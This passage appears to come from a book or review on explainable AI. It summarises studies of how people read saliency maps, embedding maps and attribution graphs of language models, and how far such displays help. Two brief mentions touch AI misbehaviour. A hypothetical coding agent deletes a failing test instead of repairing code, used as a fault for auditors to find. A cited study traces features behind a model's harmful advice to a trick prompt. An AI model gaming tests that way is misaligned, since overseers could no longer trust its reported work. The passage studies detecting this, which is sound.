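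Contrasts did not make people more accurate while they were using the AI. Accuracy was 56% with the predicted foil, 57% with the person's own choice and 58% with the conventional explanation. Contrasts also did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who used it got 14% of the answers right, while people working alone got 29% right on the same questions. In those cases the foil was an even worse choice than the AI's recommendation, so the comparison made the bad recommendation look good. A system that gives its user a strong alternative might do better.

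Using people's own choices as foils guaranteed that the foil was relevant, but people in that group felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted foil before deciding. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

This study is evidence for including contrasts in explanations, but not for presenting them in any particular format. GPT-4 wrote both the contrastive and the conventional explanations, and the contrastive ones also told people what others would choose. The test afterwards measured how well participants chose exercises, so they could improve without getting better at predicting what the AI would recommend.

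## Highlighting the parts of an input that mattered

The highlighted words in Yin and Neubig's experiment formed a simple saliency map, a heatmap that marks the parts of an input scored as mattering most to the output. These parts can be words, pixels or points on a graph. Experiments since 2017 have found that people often learn little from saliency maps, even though the maps look easy to read. People do better with them when they only need to know where to look.

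### Scoring the parts

Removal methods, like Yin and Neubig's word erasure, score each part by how far the output falls without it. Suppose a classifier gives the review "not a bad film" an 80% probability of being positive:

| Word removed | What remains | Probability of positive | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | a bad film | 10% | 70 points |
| a | not bad film | 78% | 2 points |
| bad | not a film | 45% | 35 points |
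| film | not a bad | 75% | 5 points |

The map would colour "not" darkly, "bad" half as darkly, and the other two words hardly at all. For a photograph, software hides areas of the image instead. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes a method called RISE, which covers random parts of a photograph many times. It then adds together the areas left visible, weighting each by the score the model gave that version.

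Gradient methods can score pixels as well as words. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write the gradient for one pixel as

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the model's score for label $k$ and $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$.

A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, which can be misleading. Suppose the score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stays level. If the pixel's brightness is 0.9, its gradient is 0, although blacking it out would lower the score by 0.5. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the actual photograph, then multiplies the average by the pixel's brightness. Here the average is 5/9, and 5/9 × 0.9 gives 0.5, which matches the drop from blacking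 out the pixel.

Software then has to turn the scores into colours. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) added up the absolute values of each pixel's scores across the colour channels and divided the total by the 98th percentile for that image. Without the signs, a viewer can't distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it. Scaling each image separately also gives almost every map some bright areas, even if no pixel mattered much, so the same red can stand for a large effect in one image and a small one in another.

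### What the map leaves out

In the map of "not a bad film", the word "bad" counts in favour of a positive label. A reader could conclude that the model treats "bad" as praise, although it gives "a bad film" only a 10% probability of being positive. The score applies to "bad" when it follows "not", which colours on separate words can't show. The map also doesn't show how the model would label "not a good film". Removing one word at a time can miss the main evidence. If a review calls a film "superb" and "moving", the model may stay confident when either word is removed, so both get low scores although the result depends on the two together.

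*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues that a map of an image shows people "where" to look but not "what" matters there, such as whether an animal's ears are pointed or narrow. The map also doesn't show which alternative the model's choice is being compared with. In an example from *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), highlighted fur may explain why a model chose husky over shih-tzu but not why it chose dog over cat.

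A saliency map can't mark a cause that has no specific location in the image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the examples of contrast and lighting, which are properties of the whole image. When a network fails to recognise a cat because something is missing, the map usually highlights very little.

### Three experiments from 2017 to 2020

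Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from a map which had mattered more to a network, the picture or its caption. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. In the experiment, one network had learned from captions that always matched the photograph and the other from random captions. The researchers estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without captions.

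Kim and colleagues gave fifty online workers six tasks each. In each task, the workers saw four photographs with maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the word. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment used two kinds of map, and whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not. With 300 judgements, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the maps may have helped a little, but the results rule out a large benefit for these networks.

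Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. For each question, 64 participants with a technical background saw 12 example photographs with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, in which red marked evidence for the label and blue marked evidence against it. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct answer over the 14 questions.

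Both scores are poor for this test. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a person who always predicted that it would report the animal would have scored 71%. Participants predicted a correct result in 67.3% of cases, but the network was correct in only 42.9%.

The maps did change what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they thought the network used were things a map could mark, such as legs or a tail. The figure was 54.6% among people without maps, who more often mentioned colour and background. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from general properties like these, which can also affect the output.

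Chu and colleagues tested whether maps improve decisions. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, with or without a model's estimate. Some workers also saw a map from that model. Others saw a map from a second model that had learned to use the background's brightness, or a random map highlighting an area near the picture's edge.

| What people saw with the photograph | Average error |
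|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10.0 years |
| The model's estimate | 8.4 years |
| The estimate and its real map | 8.0 years |
| The estimate and the second model's map | 8.5 years |
| The estimate and a random map | 8.7 years |
| The estimate, from a cartoon robot called Pat | 8.0 years |

The model's estimate helped, but the differences between the maps were not statistically significant. Giving the model a name and a face produced the same average error as the real maps. People rated the explanations with real maps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and those with random maps 4.71. The trial could reliably detect a difference of a year, so it may have missed a smaller one.

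This experiment shows less about understanding than the other two, because people can estimate age from a face themselves and could improve on their own guesses without knowing how the model worked. It does show that a bad map may not make people distrust the model. One participant thought the model did a poor job of finding faces but accepted its estimates because the ages sounded right.

### When location is enough

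Colin and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 1,150 people and found tasks where maps clearly helped. Participants studied 15 photographs in three batches. They saw the model's prediction for each photograph, and most groups also saw maps. After each batch, they predicted the model's output for seven new photographs without maps, though they could look back at the examples. One group saw irrelevant maps, which marked whatever tends to catch the eye in a photograph.

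The first model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to distinguish by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for some of the methods. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over slightly altered copies of an image, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse, blurry map.

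| Task | No map | Irrelevant map | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Leaf families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points when the model was using the background. In that case, a viewer who sees the snow highlighted instead of the animal knows nearly everything she needs to. For the fox images, no method did better than showing no map. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike, which supports their view that people then need to know "what" as well as "where".

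Participants in Kim and colleagues' study failed even though the picture and the word were in different places. One possible reason is that they had to compare two areas that might both contain some colour, and it is hard to add up scattered bright pixels by eye. They also saw only four photographs per task.

People who check a language model's answers often also need to know which part of the input an answer came from. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to score each sentence in a long document by its influence on a response, so that the highest-scoring ones can serve as citations. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), users saw which part of a document a model had used to answer a question. They could usually tell right answers from wrong ones and often find the right answer from the marked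 area alone.

Highlights can also make checking worse. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether language models' answers were right. When the models had highlighted supporting facts, the students took about 15 seconds (nearly a quarter) less per answer, but were also more inclined to believe the answers. The models wrote these highlights themselves, so nobody had calculated whether the marked facts influenced the answer.

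### Studies with wrong maps and with doctors

Colin and colleagues also tested whether methods with more faithful maps helped people more. They measured faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels and seeing how far the model's score dropped. The more faithful maps were no more useful, and possibly slightly less useful. But the methods also differed in how blurry or complicated their maps looked, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of faithfulness.

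In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only how correct the highlighting was. They showed 200 participants line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A highlighted stretch overlapped the part the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more with the highlighting still visible.

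People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct, but a further drop to 55% made no difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. These results qualify Chu and colleagues' finding, because wrong highlighting did worsen predictions by people who had no other information to rely on. They also confirm that correct highlighting isn't enough. Even at 100%, only some participants did well, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI used.

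Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and overreliance was less clear. Several studies of explanations based on examples or concepts reported improvements in both opinions and performance.

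*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. Since the reading with maps always came second, seeing the same scans again could explain some or all of the gain. Ud Din and colleagues also class any study with fewer than ten clinicians, a group that includes this one, as having a high risk of bias.

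Researchers still test maps by asking people for their opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. But in Baer and colleagues' study, people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and users rarely know whether it is.

### How the drawing changes the reading

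Even a faithful map can mislead people who misjudge its colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short reviews with randomly coloured words, and asked how important one word in each had been to the model. Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. Words with strong emotional meaning were rated higher too, which suggests that people were influenced by their own view of what should matter.

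Participants gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose gradually as the experiment went on. They seem to have judged each colour against the others they had seen, since a heatmap over text has no fixed reference point. In a later experiment with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars above the words, drawn in boxes of the same size. This removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained.

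The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran two experiments with 100 people in total. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase could make it seem less important. The pattern changed when the colours came from SHAP values, so a designer can't simply correct for it. Colouring whole phrases might avoid part of the problem, and Jacovi and colleagues question whether maps should score single words.

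For images, Zhao and colleagues compared heatmaps with contour lines and with masks that simply show or hide each area. Each of their 90 participants saw one type. In each trial, they viewed nine versions of a map, drawn with different settings, and selected those that captured an object well. They accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map spilled beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. They were especially tolerant of heatmaps and contour lines that spilled over.

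This tolerance could hide the errors that maps are good at revealing. If a map covers both the husky and the snow, a viewer may decide that the model has found the dog and ignore the rest. But Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the map matched the object, and did not test what people then believed about the model. *Interactivity x Explainability* also cites earlier studies in which users found the middle colours of a heatmap distracting and struggled to tell which object in a highlighted area mattered.

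### Checks before showing a heatmap

A builder can start by replacing the network's learned numbers with random ones and drawing the map again. If the new map looks like the original, the highlighting can't show users much about what the model learned. Kim and colleagues cite research in which random networks produced maps similar to those of the trained network.

The next check is to remove the highlighted parts and compare the effect with removing random parts of the same size. Repeating this with different replacements for the removed pixels, such as grey and blur, shows whether the result depends on the replacement. A map is unsafe to show if it fails this check, and may be useless to people even if it passes. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that fixing large errors is likely to matter more than slightly raising a good score.

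The highlighted display needs its own test. The builder can give a short word and a long word the same score and ask a few people which mattered more. She can also use one colour scale for all images, explain negative scores in a legend, and state the foil in the caption.

A researcher can test whether people see what a map is meant to show by hiding the label. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) did this by showing 200 people heatmaps over photographs containing at least two objects and asking which object the model was focusing on. Participants also rated their confidence, which would reveal maps that make people sure of a wrong answer. Maps that come with a label still need testing. *LLEXICORP* (2025) pairs highlighted areas with named concepts, and participants agreed only 61% of the time that the area marked the concept.

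The most demanding check uses a planted shortcut. The builder trains a copy of the model on data with a known shortcut, such as a printed word or a snowy background, and confirms that the copy relies on it. She then gives one group of people real maps, another irrelevant maps and a third none. Each group predicts the copy's output for new inputs, including some where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. If people with real maps predict no better than the others, the maps are unlikely to help them find a shortcut that nobody planted.

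## Drawing maps and graphs of a model's workings and outputs

A saliency map covers one input at a time and doesn't show the steps between a prompt and an answer. An embedding map gives an overview of many items, such as 10,000 answers, by placing them on a flat page so that items the model represents similarly lie close together. An attribution graph shows the steps from prompt to answer by joining features with arrows that indicate how strongly each contributed to the next and to the output. Both look easy to read, and readers often draw conclusions from them that the calculations behind them don't support.

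### How to make an embedding map

Suppose a company wants to know what its coding agent did in 10,000 sessions. Software turns each transcript into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, usually by running the transcript through a language model and recording the model's internal activity. A reduction method then turns each vector into two coordinates, so each transcript can be plotted as a dot on a map. Clustering software groups similar transcripts, and a language model uses a sample from each group to write a label such as "repairs failing tests".

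Each step can go wrong. A general-purpose language model may place transcripts together because they concern the same programming language, when the company wanted to know which ones involved cheating. A label based on ten transcripts may not fit the other 500 in the group. Grouping the dots on the page is riskier than grouping the original vectors, because flattening can split a real group or create a false one.

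Some distortion is unavoidable. In three dimensions, four points can all be 1 apart, at the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on a flat page no more than three points can be equally far apart. If we draw the four as a square with sides of 1, the diagonal pairs are about 1.41 apart. If we shrink the square until the diagonals are 1, the sides shrink to about 0.71. Either way, some pairs look more alike than others, though all six are equally far apart in three dimensions.

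Sometimes no map can keep each item's neighbours close, even though this is easier than preserving every distance. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that for many collections no fixed number of dimensions is enough, whatever the mapping method. For a typical network of neighbours, the number of dimensions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items.

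### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which the items vary most and ignores the rest. This can shorten the distance between two items but never lengthen it. Dots far apart on a PCA map therefore represent items that are far apart in the original data, but overlapping dots may represent items that differ greatly in a direction the map leaves out.

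The method called t-SNE concentrates on neighbours. For each item $i$, it gives every other item $j$ a share of closeness:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the true distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ adjusts for how crowded the area around $i$ is. The software moves the dots until the shares of closeness calculated from the map match these shares as well as possible. Distant items have shares near zero, so errors in their distances on the map have little effect on the match.

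The formula can also produce a map with clear groups when the data has almost none. Suppose items in the same group are 1 apart and items in different groups are 2 apart, which gives squared distances of 1 and 4. If we then add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, so the groups almost disappear. But the extra 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and cancels out, so the method treats the two collections identically and can draw the same map, with the same clear groups, for both.

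Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that any clear grouping on a t-SNE map could come from data with almost no grouping. In one demonstration, they took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced very different maps. They also found that adding one badly placed point could destroy a map of two real groups, and that points far from everything else often ended up inside a group. They chose these changes to cause trouble, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do. Earlier proofs established that t-SNE does show groups that are compact and well separated, but a gap on the map is not enough to infer a gap in the data.

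UMAP also concentrates on neighbours. It links each item to its nearest ones, then arranges the dots so that linked items are close together and others further apart. *Ptolemy* (2026) uses UMAP to map data analyses and explains how to read the map. Nearness is the most reliable sign of similarity. A long distance suggests that two analyses are unrelated, but twice the distance doesn't mean they are twice as unrelated. Being at the top or on the left means nothing, because the axes are arbitrary.

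### How people misread maps

Researchers who use these maps professionally often misread them. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers and compared what each paper used its map for with what the method preserves. The papers mostly used suitable methods to find neighbours and groups. They used suitable methods much less often to compare distances or densities, because many relied on t-SNE or UMAP, which are unsuitable for those tasks. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners, five of whom had trouble choosing a final map because different settings gave such different results. Several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

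*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that comparing groups was the most common use of dimensionality reduction, appearing in 46 of 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers often coloured the dots by a category they already knew and took visible separation as confirmation that the data could be used to tell the categories apart. Someone studying an AI model could likewise colour its right and wrong answers, see a clean split and conclude that the model internally distinguishes between them. They would need to test that conclusion on the original vectors.

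*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) measured readers' mistakes directly. Its 60 participants drew loops around groups of grey dots on maps made with twelve methods. On average, 69% of the dots they selected belonged to the correct group when they looked for groups, but only 32% did when they had to find the group nearest to a highlighted one. Readers of an ordinary map might do worse, because the researchers had tuned most of the methods beforehand using settings that other people judged best at showing the known groups.

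UMAP and t-SNE were the best methods for finding groups, at 89% and 85%. Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA for comparing distances and cite this experiment in support, but the experiment's results were mixed. In the nearest-group task, 44% of the dots that people selected with UMAP were correct, compared with 39% with PCA. However, people using PCA selected 74% of the correct group, compared with 54% with UMAP. PCA preserves large distances better mathematically, but people may still misread them when groups overlap.

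Mistakes of this kind can also reach the public. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes criticism of a large American genome study that used UMAP to plot people's genomes and coloured the dots by self-reported race. The map showed neat clusters that the method had produced, with no warning to readers. Drawing the map several times from different random starting points can reveal clusters that appear in only some runs. But a stable map can still be wrong, because on some data the method produces the same accidental pattern every time.

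These studies tested how well people read maps of data in general. Another test is needed to see whether a map of an AI model's outputs helps people understand the model. In the coding-agent example, the company could plant a rare fault in some sessions, such as deleting a test instead of repairing the code, and see who finds it. One group would get the map, another would get the same labels and counts as a plain list, and both groups could open the transcripts. The two versions would differ only in layout, so equal scores would mean that the layout adds little. A third group could get a map with its dots shuffled, as a control.

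### Arranging a few examples

Position may matter less when people have only a few examples to compare. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested this with 33 staff at a US national laboratory, who decided whether to follow a classifier's advice about the species of a leaf. The explanation showed similar leaves from the training data, including some from other species. The same leaves appeared in a grid with a column for each species, a tree that branched from the new leaf towards other species, or a network that linked similar leaves.

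The study also varied how it displayed each leaf. Some explanations showed photographs, and others showed rose charts, which are circular diagrams of measurements such as how elongated the leaf is. With photographs, people made about equally good decisions with all three layouts. In one comparison, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin from −0.28 to 0.45. With rose charts, people made better decisions using the tree than the grid. Layout may help more when the examples are hard to compare by eye.

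Photographs had a far larger effect, improving decisions by 1.9 standard deviations over rose charts. People could compare the new leaf with the examples directly, which is hard with 14 measurements. The photographs also contained details that the charts lacked, so the improvement wasn't due only to the format. Participants found the grid slightly more helpful than the tree or the network when it held photographs, and the grid is also the easiest to build.

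### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how information moved through a model as it answered one prompt. The usual method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic. It replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons, blocks whose individual units are hard to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers, so the graph needs fewer copies of the same concept.

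Software then calculates how strongly each active feature contributed to each later one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give the score for an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as

$$a_{s\to t}=f_s\,J_{s\to t}\,g_t$$

where $f_s$ is the direction that $s$ adds to the model's activity and $g_t$ is the direction that $t$ responds to. $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the rest of the network carries a signal from one to the other on this prompt. The words of the prompt and the likely outputs also become nodes (the points that arrows connect). According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a widely used open-source program for making these graphs, so do "errors", which hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

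The raw graph is too large to read, so the software prunes it. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. If five features have 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the influence, a threshold of 80% keeps the first three. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a threshold of 80% for nodes and 98% for arrows, with a limit of 7,500 features. Computing the graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a high-end processor.

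Even a pruned graph can contain hundreds of features, so someone has to group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and name each one. Doing this by hand can take a researcher one or two hours per graph.

### Following a path from Dallas to Austin

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a well-known example, the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer through an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

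The finished drawing has the prompt at the bottom, the answer at the top, and groups of features such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)" in between. The "Texas" features respond to Texas, while the "Say (Austin)" features make the model more likely to produce "Austin" as its next word. A reader starts at "Dallas" and follows the thickest arrows upwards. A strong path through "Texas" supports the two-step account, while a strong arrow straight from "Dallas" to "Say (Austin)" supports the simple association, and both can appear in one graph.

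Researchers need more than the original prompt to name the groups correctly. In that prompt, one feature was active on the word "is", so it could have been a detector for that word. Birardi and Paulo tested it on related prompts and found that it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so they named it "Say (capital)". Their software names features by applying fixed rules to such responses, which lets a researcher trace the reason for each name.

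The arrows describe the replacement model, so the reader also has to check them in the original model. If "Texas" is a real step, switching it off should make "Austin" less likely. Birardi and Paulo used a more demanding test, in which they switched off the features for one state and strengthened those for another. They tried to change the answer to Austin on prompts about the 49 other states. Their groups of features worked in 40 cases, and groups made by people worked in 38. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, worked in at most 6.

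The success rate varied widely between topics:

| Fact the model had to recall | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

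The figures are the share of swaps that produced the intended answer. They are on the high side, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap and counted the best. They also strengthened the new features to far above normal levels, and searched for a better setting if the first one failed. But they ran a similar search for the controls, so the large gaps are good evidence that the labels identify features with the right kind of influence.

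The tests provide less evidence about the arrows. Strengthening "Texas" and getting "Austin" shows that the group can affect the answer, but not that it does so through "Say (Austin)". To test that arrow, a researcher could switch off "Texas" and measure whether "Say (Austin)" becomes less active.

The result also depends on whether a researcher switches a feature off by setting it to zero, to its average level, or to its level on another prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding the important parts of a model. Heatmap tests have a similar problem with the colour that replaces removed pixels. The remedy in both cases is to try more than one option.

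### Labelling graphs automatically

Several tools from 2026 group and name features automatically. Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to related prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group them by what influences them and what they influence, then have a language model describe each group. They used this method to find groups responsible for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct giving harmful advice in response to a trick prompt.

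*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) takes the simplest approach. A language model describes each feature from five pieces of text that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. The method found a group for the middle step (the state or country) in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Switching that group off made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely.

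Patel and colleagues used AI judges to compare the automatic groups with human-made ones. A judge read descriptions of a group and of ten features, then had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human-made ones, 67% for the human-made groups and 22% for random ones. In another test, with pieces of text instead of feature descriptions, automatic and human-made groups both scored 82%.

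The first result doesn't establish that the automatic groups are better, because the software sorted features by their descriptions and the judge then tested whether those descriptions matched. A person might sensibly group features that have different descriptions but do the same job. The software also ignored where each feature was in the network and which arrows joined it to others. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture steps researchers already knew about.

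Cheap labels make it possible to search many graphs. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model pick out the ten most promising, and found two of them interesting. In one, the model continued the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active, although the prompt never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had been preparing to name a river.

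### What pruning hides

A tidy graph can leave out most of the computation. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo calculated how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the labelled groups:

| Graph | Features in groups | Groups | Influence passing through the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by software | 458 | 8 | 53% |
| Labelled by people | 21 | 5 | 30% |

Before grouping, the pruned graph had 1,182 features. The manually grouped version is much easier to read, but 70% of the influence bypasses it. The missing part may consist of many weak contributions that no single arrow would show. A thousand features with 0.05% of the influence each would add up to half the total, and a pruning rule could remove them all.

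The pruning threshold can change the graph as much as the model does. Patel and colleagues' graph of the same prompt, in the same model, has only 42 features, because they pruned more heavily and used a simpler kind of transcoder. For one of their 100 questions, the pruned graph contained no feature for the middle step. A reader might have concluded that the model skipped the step, when pruning could have removed the feature.

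These graphs leave out some influences even before pruning. In language models, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier words the model draws on, and the standard calculation holds attention fixed. Draye and colleagues list this as a limitation of their software. A graph may therefore show that information from "Dallas" reached the end of the prompt without showing why the model drew on "Dallas" rather than another word.

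A designer can warn readers about the graph's gaps by printing the share it leaves out beside it and drawing the errors as a visible node. The designer can also make the graph at two thresholds and mention only the paths that appear in both. Readers should also know that the graph covers one prompt, and that the model may answer the same question about Chicago in a different way.

None of these tests shows that a graph helps a person understand a model. Patel and colleagues relied on AI judges, and Birardi and Paulo tested the effects of features. Draye and colleagues evaluated the accuracy and speed of their software, which lets users build groups and switch them off on screen.

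### ELIA, a tool tested with students

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, February 2026) reports a study with human readers. ELIA is a website that explains the language model OLMo 2 on three pages. One shows a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. Another uses PCA to place the prompt on a three-dimensional map of tasks, such as translation or naming capitals. The third shows an attribution graph. On each page, a second AI model explains the picture in ordinary language.

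Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, used all three pages in sessions of about an hour. They rated the pages from 1 to 5 and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. They gave the clarity of the PCA plot a median rating of 5 and the heatmap's ease of use a median of 3, the lowest in the study. In interviews, students said the main attribution graph showed too much at once, but they praised a tool that isolated the connections of a single feature.

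Eidt and Feldhus conclude that people prefer interactive displays to static ones. The ratings can't establish this, because the pages explained different things and the paper describes the heatmap as interactive too. Clarity and ease of use are also separate questions, and ratings of them don't measure whether a student read the plot correctly. A PCA plot with some well-separated clusters can look clear to someone who misjudges the overlapping ones.

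The comprehension scores were close to perfect:

| Experience with language models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 |
| Expert | 1.00 |

The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts. But they report no control condition in which people answered the questions without the written explanations, and no test before people used the site, so there is no evidence that a gap existed.

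The high scores make the problem worse. Novices averaged 0.95, or about 8.6 correct answers out of nine. If the questions were easy, everyone would do well with or without ELIA, and experts could not score much higher than novices even if they understood more. The students also often relied on the person running the session for help, which could have raised the novices' scores in particular.

The lack of a significant correlation also doesn't show that there is no relationship. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. In Eidt and Feldhus's study, scores rose with experience, as they would if some of the gap remained.

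ELIA also checks its own explanations, and marked 87% to 100% of their claims as verified, depending on the type of explanation. A program compares claims about numbers with the data, which is a useful safeguard, but vaguer claims are judged by the same AI model that wrote them. In one example, that model interpreted high activity in the last layers of the model being explained as a sign of confidence. It then approved this claim because late layers generally finalise the output, which is no evidence of confidence.

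A better trial could give some students only the pictures, some only the written explanations, some both, and the rest just the prompt and the answer. The questions would have to be hard enough that experts got some wrong. They could ask students to predict what the model would say with the "Texas" group switched off, and the researchers could then switch it off to check each prediction.

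## Letting users question and manipulate the explanation

A student who switches off the "Texas" features in an attribution graph can see what the model answers without them, which she could not learn from a printed graph. Zooming in only shows her details that the printed graph already contains. Both displays are interactive, so a finding that "interactive explanations help" is hard to interpret until we know what the user could do.

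### Five kinds of control

| What the user does | Example | What she gains over a static display |
|---|---|---|
| Steps through the explanation | Reveals a solution one line at a time | No new information, but she can check each step before reading the next |
| Filters it | Hides all but the most important parts of a bird | No new information, but she can find relevant parts or cases quickly |
| Changes the input | Makes a red wing blue | The model's output for a case that nobody prepared in advance |
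| Changes internal features | Switches off "Texas" | Evidence of whether the feature affects the output |
| Asks questions | "What does the red area mean?" | An answer to whatever she personally did not understand |

Stepping and filtering can help users in the same way that Larkin and Simon said diagrams do, by saving them from searching and remembering. When a user changes an input or a feature, the model runs again, so she can collect evidence that the designer never thought to include. This takes longer, and she has to decide which changes are worth trying.

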